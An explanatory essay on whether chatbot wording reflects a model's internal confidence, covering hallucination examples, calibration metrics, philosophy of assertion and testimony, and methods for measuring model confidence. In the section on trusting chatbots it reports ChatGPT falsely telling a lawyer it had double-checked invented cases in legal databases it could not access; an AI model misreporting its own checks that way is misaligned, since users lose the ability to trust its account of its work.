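# Whether AI-generated text reliably signals the system's confidence, and how users infer it

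## The model's confidence, the text's and the reader's

A language model learns to predict text piece by piece and writes answers by sampling from those predictions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models trained further as assistants. Their answers can sound firm or tentative, and readers can usually judge how far to trust them only by the wording. How well the wording guides them depends on whether it reflects anything in the model that amounts to confidence, and on how readers interpret it.

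For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots in May 2025 for the title of first author Adam Kalai's dissertation. None of the models searched the web. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the university and year as Carnegie Mellon, 2002. DeepSeek's chatbot answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005, and Meta's Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. None gave the correct title, which is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon, 2001).

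Someone who read only ChatGPT's answer had very little basis for judging whether it was true. It gave the right field and university, the year was off by one, and the printed excerpt contains no "perhaps" or "I think". A true answer would have looked the same. Comparing the answers from all three chatbots would have shown that at least two were wrong, but few people make such comparisons. Repeating a question to a single model can expose the same problem. Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The different dates suggest that the model did not strongly favour any one of them, but no single reply contained a hint of that.

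### How a model writes an answer

The way a language model generates text helps explain why the three dates differ even though each is stated firmly. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), uses the example "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The system then draws one word at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "all", it adds the word to the text, the model computes new probabilities (now "the" has 0.77), and the cycle repeats. Real systems work with tokens, which are words or parts of words, but the procedure is the same.

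The model acquires its probabilities in pretraining, by repeatedly predicting the next word in a very large body of text. It learns to answer questions this way because answers often follow questions in that text. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" the word "Charles" is probable, and after "Charles" so is "Darwin". When the question is about an obscure dissertation, the model still has to predict some next words, and a plausible title is far more probable than gibberish. The training text also has no labels that mark statements as true or false, as OpenAI's plain-language account of the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), points out.

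Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into instruction tuning, in which the model is trained on hundreds of thousands of questions and other instructions paired with responses; preference alignment, which pushes it towards responses that people prefer; and reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards it for solving problems. Post-training sets much of an assistant's tone, including how readily it hedges.

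The model assigns a probability to each word, so it makes sense to look for confidence inside the model. But this is the probability of a word in its context, and it can be low for reasons unrelated to doubt about the facts. For example, an answer naming Darwin could begin with "Charles", "The naturalist" or "It was", and the probability is split among them. The model samples hedges like any other words. They will appear where an answer is shaky only if training has taught the model to put them there, which the sampling procedure does not guarantee.

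### Four things that can come apart

In the birthday exchange it helps to keep four quantities separate.

Intrinsic confidence is how strongly the model itself favours an answer. Researchers estimate it from the model's probabilities, from the numerical states inside the network, or from repeated answers. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, for instance, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) ask the same question many times and calculate the share of replies that do not contradict the answer being tested. If a model gave three different birthdays for the same person, three answers would be too few for a measurement, but the initial estimate would be low because each answer contradicts the other two.

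Expressed confidence is how sure the text sounds, judged from its wording alone. A bare "15-06" is a plain statement, meaning a claim with no epistemic marker (a word or phrase, such as "perhaps" or "definitely", that shows how sure a speaker is). Perceived confidence is the probability, in a reader's judgment after reading the answer, that it is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues call this "human confidence" and contrast it with "model confidence" in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Accuracy is whether an answer is right or, over many answers, the share that are right.

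Expressed and perceived confidence are easy to confuse, partly because researchers often define one in terms of the other. Yona and her co-authors score a sentence's decisiveness as the probability a reader would assign to its claim from the wording alone, and they use a language model as the reader. Actual readers also draw on their knowledge of the subject and their opinion of the product, so two people can perceive different levels of confidence in the same sentence even though its expressed confidence is the same.

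In the birthday case, the model's intrinsic confidence was apparently low but its wording was firm. A reader is just as badly off when a model strongly favours a false answer and words it firmly. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" because the wording matches the model's confidence, even though the answer is false. Asking again would not expose these errors, because the model would give the same answer each time.

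### Calibration, discrimination and faithfulness

Confidence of any kind can be good or bad in more than one way, and common measures do not all assess the same quality.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy over many answers. Kalai and colleagues borrow the old comparison with a weather forecaster: on the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. The usual measure of how far confidence falls short of this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

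ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence in bin − share correct in bin|

Zero is perfect. Because the formula takes absolute values, an ECE of 0.3 does not tell whether confidence was too high or too low.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, case by case. Its usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC, which has a simple reading: pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and the AUC is the chance that the right one had the higher confidence. In practice one compares every right answer with every wrong one:

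AUC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Ties normally get half credit, but the formula that Steyvers and colleagues print counts only strict wins. The difference matters when many answers share the same confidence. Under the strict rule, a person who gave every answer the same probability would score 0 instead of 0.5, as if they had ranked every wrong answer above every right one.

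A model's confidence can be well calibrated without discriminating between correct and incorrect answers. Yona and her co-authors give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help anyone tell which answers to believe.

Faithfulness is agreement between a model's expressed and intrinsic confidence. Yona and her co-authors score it by averaging the gap between the two across claims. The score does not depend on accuracy, so a model can be faithful even when its answer is wrong. A model that adds "I might be mistaken" to a correct answer it gives every time is unfaithful.

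### Ten invented answers

To see how these measures behave together, suppose a model answers ten questions. Its intrinsic confidence is 0.8 on five of them, and four of those answers are right. Its confidence is 0.4 on the other five, and two of those are right.

The model is perfectly calibrated. It is right on four of its five answers at 0.8 confidence and two of its five at 0.4, so both gaps are zero, and so is the ECE. The AUC compares each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and the lower confidence in 2. The other 10 pairs are ties, 4 at 0.8 and 6 at 0.4. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

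Now suppose all ten answers reach the reader as plain statements. The reader knows nothing about the subject and gives each answer a 0.9 chance of being right. All ten fall into one bin, with average confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so the reader's ECE is 0.3. All 24 pairs are ties, so the reader's AUC is 0.5. The model's confidence contained information about which answers were doubtful, but the text conveyed none of it to the reader.

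Suppose instead that the wording follows the model's confidence. The answers at 0.8 come with "I'm fairly sure" and the answers at 0.4 with "this is a guess, and more likely wrong than right". If the reader takes these phrases to mean 0.8 and 0.4, the reader's confidence matches the model's. The table also includes a case where every answer has the same mild hedge and the reader gives each 0.6.

| | Model's own confidence | Reader, all plain statements | Reader, same hedge on all | Reader, matched wording |
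|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five answers, four right | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Five answers, two right | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Wrong answers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

As the uniform hedge column shows, hedging every answer equally fully corrects the reader's calibration, but the reader still cannot tell a reliable answer from an unreliable one. The ECE alone does not reveal this problem. If the hedge conveys 0.6 confidence, it differs from the model's confidence by 0.2 on every answer, too low on five and too high on the other five.

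Matched wording closes both gaps only on the assumption that the reader interprets each phrase as the model's actual confidence. A reader who took the phrases to mean 0.9 and 0.6 would have an ECE of 0.15, though the AUC would stay at 17/24 because it depends only on the order. Something similar happens when users ask a model to report its own confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares such reports with internal confidence and finds that reports spread over a range can carry useful information about rank while remaining badly calibrated.

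The model is wrong four times under every wording, but matched wording changes what the reader can do about it. Someone who acts only on answers that seem more likely right than wrong would act on all ten plain statements and be wrong four times. With matched wording, the same person would act on five answers and be wrong once, but would pass over two right answers. Withholding less confident answers can lose many more right ones. Yona and her co-authors simulated 25,000 answers with nearly perfect calibration and an AUC that was also 0.71. The simulated model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce wrong answers from 25% of the total to 5%. They take this as a reason to let models answer and hedge instead of staying silent.

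The example also assumes that the model is calibrated. When it isn't, faithful wording passes the miscalibration on to readers who believe it. If only one of the five answers at 0.8 had been right, "I'm fairly sure" would have been just as faithful, but the reader who believed it would again have had an ECE of 0.3.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

In an invented example every number is in view. Actual studies usually see some of them, and which ones they see limits what follows.

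By measuring models, researchers can establish how intrinsic confidence relates to accuracy and, if they have some way of scoring the wording, how wording relates to intrinsic confidence. They cannot get the reader's 0.9 this way. That number was stipulated, and a model playing the reader can at best predict it. Researchers have to ask people who read the answers whether a plain statement strikes them as near-certain or merely as the way chatbots talk.

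Readers' ratings in experiments don't show how confident the model was. If people rate plain statements at 0.9, they do so whether the model's confidence was 0.8 or 0.4. Often the text wasn't a free expression of the model's confidence either. In one of their experiments, Steyvers and his co-authors told the models to say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". This is a sound way to learn how people respond to such phrases, but it doesn't show when a model would use them unprompted.

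Claims about the whole chain from model to reader require measuring both the model's confidence and the reader's on the same answers. Steyvers and his co-authors did this and found AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78 for the models, against about 0.6 for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. For the multiple-choice questions, however, they took the model's confidence from its probabilities for the answer letters, then prompted it again for the explanation that people saw.

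Training experiments can show that different rewards or examples change how a model words its answers. They don't by themselves show that the new hedges follow the model's intrinsic confidence, because, as Yona and her co-authors note, a model could learn to hedge whenever a question names somebody obscure. Records of deployed systems show what people did with real answers, but usually don't include the probabilities behind those answers. Measurement alone can't settle whether a statistic such as the share of consistent replies should be called confidence, or whether a sentence can express confidence if nobody believed it. That depends on what a sentence ordinarily shows about the person who says it.

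## What a sentence shows about its speaker's beliefs

Someone who reads "The bank is open on Sundays" knows what would make the sentence true, but not whether the writer believes it. The writer may have seen the opening hours, guessed, lied, or copied the sentence from a phrasebook, and the words would be the same in each case. The same is true of a hedged sentence such as "I think the bank is open on Sundays", which is just as easy to understand but still leaves the reader to work out whether anybody holds that belief.

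Much later work on assertion starts from a distinction drawn by the German logician Gottlob Frege. His 1918 essay "Thought" separates grasping a thought, judging that it is true, and asserting it, which means making the judgement known. Someone who asks whether the bank is open on Sundays grasps the same thought as someone who says that it is, but hasn't judged it true. People usually assert things with indicative sentences, but Frege pointed out that using one isn't enough to make an assertion, because an actor on stage speaks in indicatives without asserting anything. Adding "it is true that" doesn't help, since the actor can say those words too.

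Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, argued in "Communication and Convention" (1984) that no sign in a language could guarantee a speaker's sincerity. Suppose speakers were supposed to attach a special sign only to sentences they sincerely asserted, much as Frege's logical notation has a stroke that marks a judgement. Liars, jokers and actors would use the sign too, because they want to seem sincere, so the language would be no better off than before. Davidson imagines an actor whose script has him shout "Fire!" and then "I mean it! Look at the smoke!" When the theatre really catches fire, he shouts the same words to the audience, but anything he could add to convince them might also have been in the script.

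Davidson's argument also applies to epistemic markers. A bluffer can say "definitely", and someone who is quite sure can say "I'm only guessing" to seem modest or to avoid blame. The argument rules out a guarantee that speakers believe what they say, but their words can still be good evidence that they do. Most people who say that the bank is open on Sundays believe it. Their words must be good evidence because of things outside the words, namely the speaker's obligations and interests and what hearers can do about a false statement.

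### What connects words to beliefs among people

A sentence shows something about its speaker's beliefs partly because people hold one another to rules about what they may assert. Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), argues that one must assert something only if one knows it. He points out that "How do you know?" is a natural challenge to a plain statement, and that "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds wrong even though both halves could be true. He also argues that someone who knows only the odds of a lottery shouldn't flatly tell a friend "Your ticket didn't win", even if there were a million tickets. On this view, someone who makes a plain statement claims more than a high probability, and a speaker who knows only the odds should mention them.

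Jennifer Lackey's "Norms of Assertion" (2007) defends a weaker rule, under which speakers may assert a claim if it would be reasonable for them to believe it. Her main example is a teacher whose religious faith keeps her from believing in evolution, but who recognises that the evidence supports it and teaches her pupils that humans evolved. Lackey thinks the teacher does nothing wrong. If she is right, a proper plain statement can show that the speaker has good grounds for a claim without showing that she believes it. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) lists belief and truth as further candidates for the rule. Under any of these rules, a hearer learns something from a statement only if speakers mostly follow the rule.

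Paul Grice's account of conversation adds a reason to expect that they will. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), he proposes that people in conversation share a purpose and fit their contributions to it. Under his maxim of quality, speakers should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. Under his maxim of quantity, they should give as much information as the purpose requires. Together, these maxims explain how the absence of a hedge can be informative. A cooperative speaker who had serious doubts about the bank's hours, and knew that the hearer was about to walk there, would mention them. If the speaker doesn't, the hearer infers that there were no doubts worth mentioning. This inference works only if the speaker notices doubts and chooses words with the hearer's needs in mind. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, adds that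 the fit between speech and purpose can't be accidental, since an accidental fit would be too fragile to explain the stable patterns of human talk.

Speakers are also accountable for what they say. Guido Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that someone who tells a person the bank is open on Sundays is responsible to that person for the claim being true and for having good reason to make it. Hearers remember who has let them down. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), describes how they track a speaker's reliability separately for different subjects, and for statements that begin with something like "this is just a guess". Hedges are therefore useful among people who know each other, because a speaker who is wrong after "I'm certain" loses more credibility than one who is wrong after "I'm guessing", and so has reason to choose the phrase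 carefully. A hearer who is still unsure can ask how the speaker knows, or which part of the claim seems weakest.

### Checking speakers and believing by default

Researchers disagree about how much hearers use these safeguards. Dan Sperber and six co-authors argue in "Epistemic Vigilance" (2010) that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Some assess whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and others test the content against what the hearer already believes. Sperber and his co-authors compare this vigilance to walking through a crowd, where people aren't constantly suspicious. They trust each other to keep a predictable course and watch just closely enough to notice when someone doesn't.

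In "How Mental Systems Believe" (1991), the psychologist Daniel Gilbert sides with Spinoza against Descartes, arguing that understanding a statement already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a second, effortful step. He and two colleagues had tested this the year before by showing people definitions of supposedly Hopi words, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. On some trials, a tone interrupted participants just after the signal. The interruption made them more likely to remember false definitions as true, but no more likely to remember true ones as false. Sperber and his co-authors reply that participants had no reason to care what the words meant, so they had no reason to be vigilant.

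Communication researcher Timothy Levine set out his truth-default theory in 2014. He thinks people ordinarily presume that others are honest, without considering that they might be lying. They start to doubt when something prompts them, such as an apparent motive to lie, a shifty manner, an inconsistency, a clash with known facts or a warning from someone else. Levine considers this default sensible because most people are honest most of the time and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies.

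A chatbot offers few such prompts because it has no obvious motive to lie and no demeanor to give it away. ChatGPT's false answer about Adam Kalai's dissertation didn't contradict itself or anything a stranger was likely to know about him. Levine's justification for the default doesn't apply to chatbots, because most people's honesty doesn't indicate how often a program makes mistakes. Readers who know something about the subject could still use the content checks that Sperber and his co-authors describe, but people who ask a question usually don't know the facts.

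Philosophers of testimony argue about when hearers ought to believe a speaker. Parker DuVall's master's thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (2026), reviews the main positions. Reductionists require positive reasons for thinking a speaker reliable, while their opponents let hearers believe a speaker whom they have no reason to doubt. Elizabeth Fricker, a reductionist, calls the presumption of trustworthiness gullibility. She argues that a hearer should look for the best explanation of the speaker's statement. A friend who reports flying saucers may be joking, may have lost her mind, or may have seen them. The hearer should believe her only if the best explanation is that she is sincere and competent.

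If we ask Fricker's question about DeepSeek-V3's reply that Kalai was born on 15 June, the best explanation is that training made some date probable at that point and sampling selected this one. This explanation doesn't involve sincerity. DuVall concludes that immediate, automatic trust in language models is unjustified on each of the main accounts of testimony, including the permissive ones, but allows that a model can count as a credible expert under the right conditions.

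### Which safeguards apply to a chatbot

In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), P.D. Magnus argues that hardly any of a chatbot's sentences show what it believes. When a student says she comes from Vermont, her teacher assumes that she knows where she comes from and is being sincere. But a speaker can be sincere only if what she says could differ from what she believes, and Magnus argues that this isn't possible for chatbots because they have no beliefs in the usual sense. (Measurement could partly settle whether they have something close enough to degrees of belief.) If he is right, a chatbot's "I'm fairly sure" is neither sincere nor insincere.

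Style also fails as a guide to what a model knows. Magnus observes that when somebody writes like a physicist, readers take this as some evidence of knowledge. This works fairly well for human writers because it is hard to learn to write like a physicist without learning some physics. But a model trained on physicists' prose picks up their phrasing, including where they usually put "approximately" and "to first order", and can use it in a wrong answer.

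Philosophers disagree about whether users can learn how reliable a chatbot is. Magnus denies that a chatbot has a single rate of true statements to learn, because accuracy varies with the product, the topic and the wording of the prompt, and companies change their systems between conversations. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, make openness to sanction a condition of assertion and, according to Williams and Bayne, think users can keep track of a given chatbot's reliability. Both views can be partly right. Someone who asks one version of one product for the same kind of thing every day will learn roughly how often it fails, but can't assume that the record holds for other subjects or after the next update. Nor can the user make the chatbot choose its next "I'm certain" more carefully, as a friend would after an embarrassing mistake. Human ratings during post-training have a similar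 effect in advance, though how well they work depends on what the raters reward.

A user can ask a chatbot whether it is sure, but the answer may be as unfounded as the original claim. In 2023 a court fined two American lawyers who had cited judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. Magnus recounts that one of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that it had double-checked and found them in legal databases, which it had no access to. Questioning a witness further can expose contradictions because the answers draw on the same memory as the original testimony, whereas ChatGPT's follow-up answer was another piece of probable text. A commenter under Benson-Tilsen's post objects that newer models look things up and correct themselves as they work. This is an improvement, and if a chatbot links to a court's record, the reader can check the record instead of relying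 on the chatbot's word. Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, would let chatbots state high-stakes claims without qualification only if they gave a justification that the public can check and challenge.

A hedge could be useful even if none of the human safeguards applied. Almotahari borrows a distinction from the philosopher Edward Craig between an informant, who tells somebody something, and an indicator, from which somebody can tell something. A clock is an indicator: it has no beliefs about the time and can't be sincere, but people rely on it because it keeps time. In the same way, readers could rely on a particular model's hedges if they separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Readers would need to know that somebody had tested the hedges, and under what conditions.

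### Benson-Tilsen's argument that text does not screen off thought

Benson-Tilsen thinks that reading generated text in this way misses most of what communication is for. The argument of his post, published on the forum LessWrong, runs as follows:

1. When people share words, they care mainly about the mental elements that produced the words.
2. As of 2025, text from a language model has no such elements behind it.
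3. So such text can't play the role in communication that human text plays.
4. So people shouldn't share it as if someone had written it, and it is unwise to read it as if someone had.

He anticipates an objection to the first premise. Suppose two people think in quite different ways but publish identical texts. A reader has only the text, so the thinking behind it can make no difference. In the vocabulary of probability, the objection is that text "screens off" thought: once the reader knows the text, learning how it came about adds nothing. For the truth of a claim, this would mean

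P(claim is true | text, process) = P(claim is true | text).

The equation is generally false, as an invented example shows. Ann writes "I'm fairly sure" only after looking something up, and 90% of her claims with that phrase are right. A program adds the phrase to every answer, and 60% of its answers are right. A reader who sees the phrase and thinks Ann and the program are equally likely to have written it should give the claim a probability of 0.75. The reader should change that to 0.9 after learning that Ann wrote it, or to 0.6 after learning that the program did, even though the text is the same.

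Besides evidence that a text is true, Benson-Tilsen wants its author to have staked some reputation on it and to be able to give examples, define terms and say what still seems doubtful. He also values how a person's choice of words reveals their thinking, even when the result is clumsy or literally false. Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in Daily Nous's *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), argues that when a human expert produces a philosophical text, that is evidence that its view deserves thought, and stronger evidence than if a model had produced it. Readers with limited time need such evidence before they have worked through the argument.

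Several commenters rejected the first premise as too broad. One said that most texts tell him something about the world, and that he cares far more whether they are accurate than what produced them. Another proposed two extreme cases. The first is a post containing only a 2,000-digit number that anyone can verify to be a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a famous unproved claim in arithmetic. The second is a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, gathered in nursing homes. If a model turned out to have written both, the number would keep its value but the accounts would be worthless.

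The number keeps its value because the reader can verify it, and once they have, how it was produced no longer matters. A birthday or dissertation title is an intermediate case, because someone could look it up but the person asking a chatbot usually hasn't. Until they do, even a reader with no interest in the author's mind has a reason to care how the sentence was produced, as the example of Ann and the program shows. So the commenters are right that Benson-Tilsen overstates what people want from texts, but they don't show that readers can judge unverified text without considering where it came from.

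Others attacked the second premise, and one of them said that simply interacting with a model contradicts it. Benson-Tilsen replies that he has no strong reason to deny that models have internal states that handle grammar, or facts such as that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq. He thinks they lack the deeper process by which people form new concepts, which he considers much more important. It may be more important to someone reading an essay to see a mind at work, but a hedge on a factual answer requires much less. His argument leaves open the possibility that a model's internal states are weaker for less familiar facts, and that its wording could in principle reflect the difference.

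One commenter thought that the practical conclusion didn't need the second premise, because even if language models had minds, text from a model would not be the testimony of the person who posted it. Another compared posting generated text to hiring a ghostwriter, which raises much the same problem but used to be too expensive to be common. A commenter also pointed out that if someone asks a model to summarise a document, reviews the result closely and posts it with a note that the summary is good, the note is plainly that person's testimony. Benson-Tilsen accepts that his objection weakens as a person changes more of the generated text, but he doubts that careful people would leave much of it unchanged, since anyone who had investigated a subject thoroughly could write something better. A commenter called this false, because making prose readable is a separate skill that not everyone has.

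### Whether a chatbot asserts anything

Philosophers increasingly write about whether the chatbot itself might be a speaker. Williams and Bayne give three reasons for taking the idea seriously. First, chatbots are useful because they are often informative, so informing people is arguably part of their function. Second, they seem to use words for different purposes. People call a false sentence a hallucination when a chatbot presents it as fact, but don't mind it in a short story they asked for. Third, chatbots do, to an impressive degree, what hearers expect of someone who has asserted something, such as defending a claim when challenged and retracting it when shown to be wrong.

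Against this, Butlin and Viebahn set two requirements for assertion. First, the output must have the function of describing things, which the output of a model that has only been pretrained lacks but that of a model tuned for correctness may have. Second, other agents must be able to sanction the speaker. According to Williams and Bayne, they take this to mean that hearers track the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. To show why the last condition matters, they imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting bad readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to criticism, but the complaints don't punish it, because nothing is good or bad for a thermometer. They think the same is true of present chatbots.

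Almotahari reaches the same conclusion by drawing on Grice. He rejects the argument that if an airport announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, it must also be one when a computer makes it over the same loudspeaker, because passengers learn from both in the same way. He denies that they do. When one person learns from another's word, the speaker has cooperated, which requires what he calls discursive respect, a disposition to give the hearer's purpose its proper weight in deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. In a joint undertaking, anyone who receives this respect owes it in return, since taking it without giving it is free riding. If language models showed people discursive respect, people would therefore owe it to them. Almotahari holds that people don't, and concludes that the models lack this respect and so can't cooperate or assert.

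The argument depends heavily on the claim that nobody owes a language model this respect, which people who take the moral standing of AI systems seriously may not accept. Almotahari also says that his use of "assertion" is partly a decision about terminology. But the capacity he describes is what lets a hearer infer from an unhedged statement that the speaker has no doubt. If a chatbot doesn't weigh what its user needs to know, its plain statements can't support that inference, whether or not they are called assertions.

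Some philosophers say that a person or company speaks through the machine. Philip Nickel compares it to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The father is making the request and is responsible for it, even though his daughter does the talking. Williams and Bayne object that nobody plays the father's role in an ordinary chatbot conversation, because no human has seen the answer or decided what it should contain. The comparison fits better when an organisation has endorsed the output in advance, as when a police department lets a system issue traffic fines. Courts are under more pressure to identify someone responsible. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes the Garcia lawsuit, in which the complaint holds Character.AI responsible for its chatbots' words, while the company's motion to dismiss implied that the user was responsible. In a defamation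 case in Georgia, OpenAI argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot stated.

These views explain hedges poorly, whatever their merits for settling liability. If DeepSeek-V3 had written that Kalai was "probably" born on 15 June, the word would not have expressed the confidence of the company, where nobody had considered the question, or of the user, who had only asked it. Löhr argues that proxies can't close the gap in responsibility either, because a speaker is responsible to a particular hearer for the truth of an assertion, and a chatbot's owner is a poor substitute for the chatbot itself. He thinks we must either deny that chatbots speak or extend the notion of responsibility to cover them, and he prefers to extend it.

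Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, suggests that users are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who asserts things, much as a cardboard box can be a fire engine. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, likewise recommends treating AI, when appropriate, as if it were a human testifier. On the make-believe view, "I'm fairly sure" is the character's dialogue. A novelist can write a doctor who is certain of a diagnosis without having any opinion on it, and a model could produce a confident assistant regardless of the model's own probabilities. The fiction may still be useful if the character's confidence happens to follow something in the model. Magnus notes, though, that Mallory's account doesn't settle whether anyone should believe what the character says.

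Williams and Bayne think this puts chatbots too close to calculators, and propose a middle category. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day has done something like asserting that she went to the zoo, though she only partly understands words, other minds and the rules of assertion. They call this proto-assertion and think that chatbots do it too, with a different mixture of strengths and gaps. Critics of such gradations, including Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, hold that something either is a speech act or isn't. The graded view seems more useful here because it allows each feature to be assessed separately. A chatbot may be good at retracting a claim when corrected but bad at hedging it beforehand, and a yes-or-no answer about whether it makes assertions wouldn't show either of these things.

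### Generated text under a person's name

Unlike a chatbot's users, readers of a report or post that a person has published with a model's help often don't know that a program was involved. Suppose a council official asks a chatbot to draft a report on a flood, and it writes, "A blocked culvert probably caused the flooding." She publishes the report under her own name, but an engineer may have told her that the culvert was certainly to blame, or she may never have thought about the cause. The model may have written "probably" only because that is the usual wording in reports about the causes of floods, so the word may reflect neither her belief nor the model's confidence.

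Some of the human safeguards remain in this case. The official has a reputation, and residents can ask her how she knows. If the culvert turns out to have been clear, she can't excuse herself by saying that a model wrote the sentence, which Benson-Tilsen compares to falsifying one's accounts. The sentence therefore has an asserter, who is answerable in a way that no chatbot is. But her choice of words no longer shows residents how sure she was, and they have no reason to suspect this, because everything else about the report suggests that the words are hers.

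A writer who checks an AI-generated draft can make it reflect her own confidence only if she checks the hedges as well as the facts. If she looks only for errors, she will pass over "The culvert probably caused the flood", since it isn't false if the culvert did cause the flood. She would have to ask whether she is as sure as each sentence sounds, including the sentences without hedges. This takes much of the effort that the draft was meant to save.

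The commenter who thought of the veterans' accounts applied the same test to a real LessWrong post, whose author had generated the text with Claude Opus 4.1 and then edited it substantially. The post contained many instances of "I think", which the commenter considered relatively innocent, and some personal statements that seemed more serious, such as one about the author's unsupervised time online as a teenager. The author then published the draft he had written before using the model. It contained the two personal passages the commenter had picked out, word for word, and the commenter accepted them as honest. The instances of "I think" also matter, because each one indicates how firmly the author holds a claim. Nobody could have told from the finished post alone which of them he had written and which the model had added.

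## Measuring confidence inside the model

A model's "I think" can indicate how doubtful a claim is only if something inside the model varies with the doubt. Researchers look for this in four main ways: they read the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, show the model its own answer and measure the probability it assigns to the word "true", compare repeated answers to the same question, or examine the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes as it processes text. Each method yields a number called the model's confidence, and the four numbers can differ for the same answer.

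### Four estimates and what they assume

The simplest estimate multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. The model already computes these, and they are easy to interpret when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Longer answers are harder to interpret, partly because the product shrinks as they get longer. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of 50 words that each have a probability of 0.8, whose combined probability is about 0.000014. The estimate also assumes that the probability of one wording can represent the probability of its meaning, although probability is split among different wordings of the same answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) that it isn't clear how to turn token probabilities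 into confidence in a claim, such as that the capital of France is Paris.

A true-or-false question avoids that problem. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". They used the probability of "(A)", which they called P(True), as the model's confidence. The method assumes that a model can judge its own answers and that the probability of "(A)" depends on the answer's merits rather than the question's form. It also treats the answer like anyone else's text, since a model usually cannot tell whether it wrote the text it is given. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%. Examples improved it, and for short answers, showing the model five of its own attempts also helped. For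 example, a prompt asking whether James Monroe was the third president would also show that the model had proposed Thomas Jefferson twice.

Sampling consistency is the share of repeated answers that don't contradict the one being tested, as in the case of Adam Kalai's three birthdays. Semantic entropy uses the same repeated answers but measures how widely they spread. One sorts them into groups by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall together, and takes the share p of answers in each group:

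semantic entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

It is 0 when every answer means the same thing, 1 when the answers split evenly between two meanings, and higher when they scatter further.

Both measures assume that answers vary because the model is uncertain. But a model asked to name a prime number could give a different correct answer each time and appear very uncertain. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that differing details in the sampled answers can raise the entropy even when the main answer is correct. It also notes the opposite problem, that a model that replies "I don't know" every time has low entropy, as if it were certain of an answer.

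The amount of variation also depends on a setting called temperature. Before sampling, the system converts the model's raw score x for each token into a probability, using the temperature T:

p(token) = e^(x/T) ÷ (sum of e^(x/T) over all tokens)

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most probable tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Keeling and Street object that an experimenter could make a model look more or less confident by changing the temperature or by sampling only from the most probable tokens. They suggest that the least arbitrary choice is to use the training temperature, typically 1, and exclude no tokens.

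The fourth method uses a probe, a small separate model trained to predict something from a language model's hidden states. Ji and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Other researchers train probes to predict whether a statement is true. Kadavath and colleagues built a similar predictor called P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". They added an output to a model and trained it, along with the rest of the network, to predict from the question alone what share of 30 sampled answers would be right.

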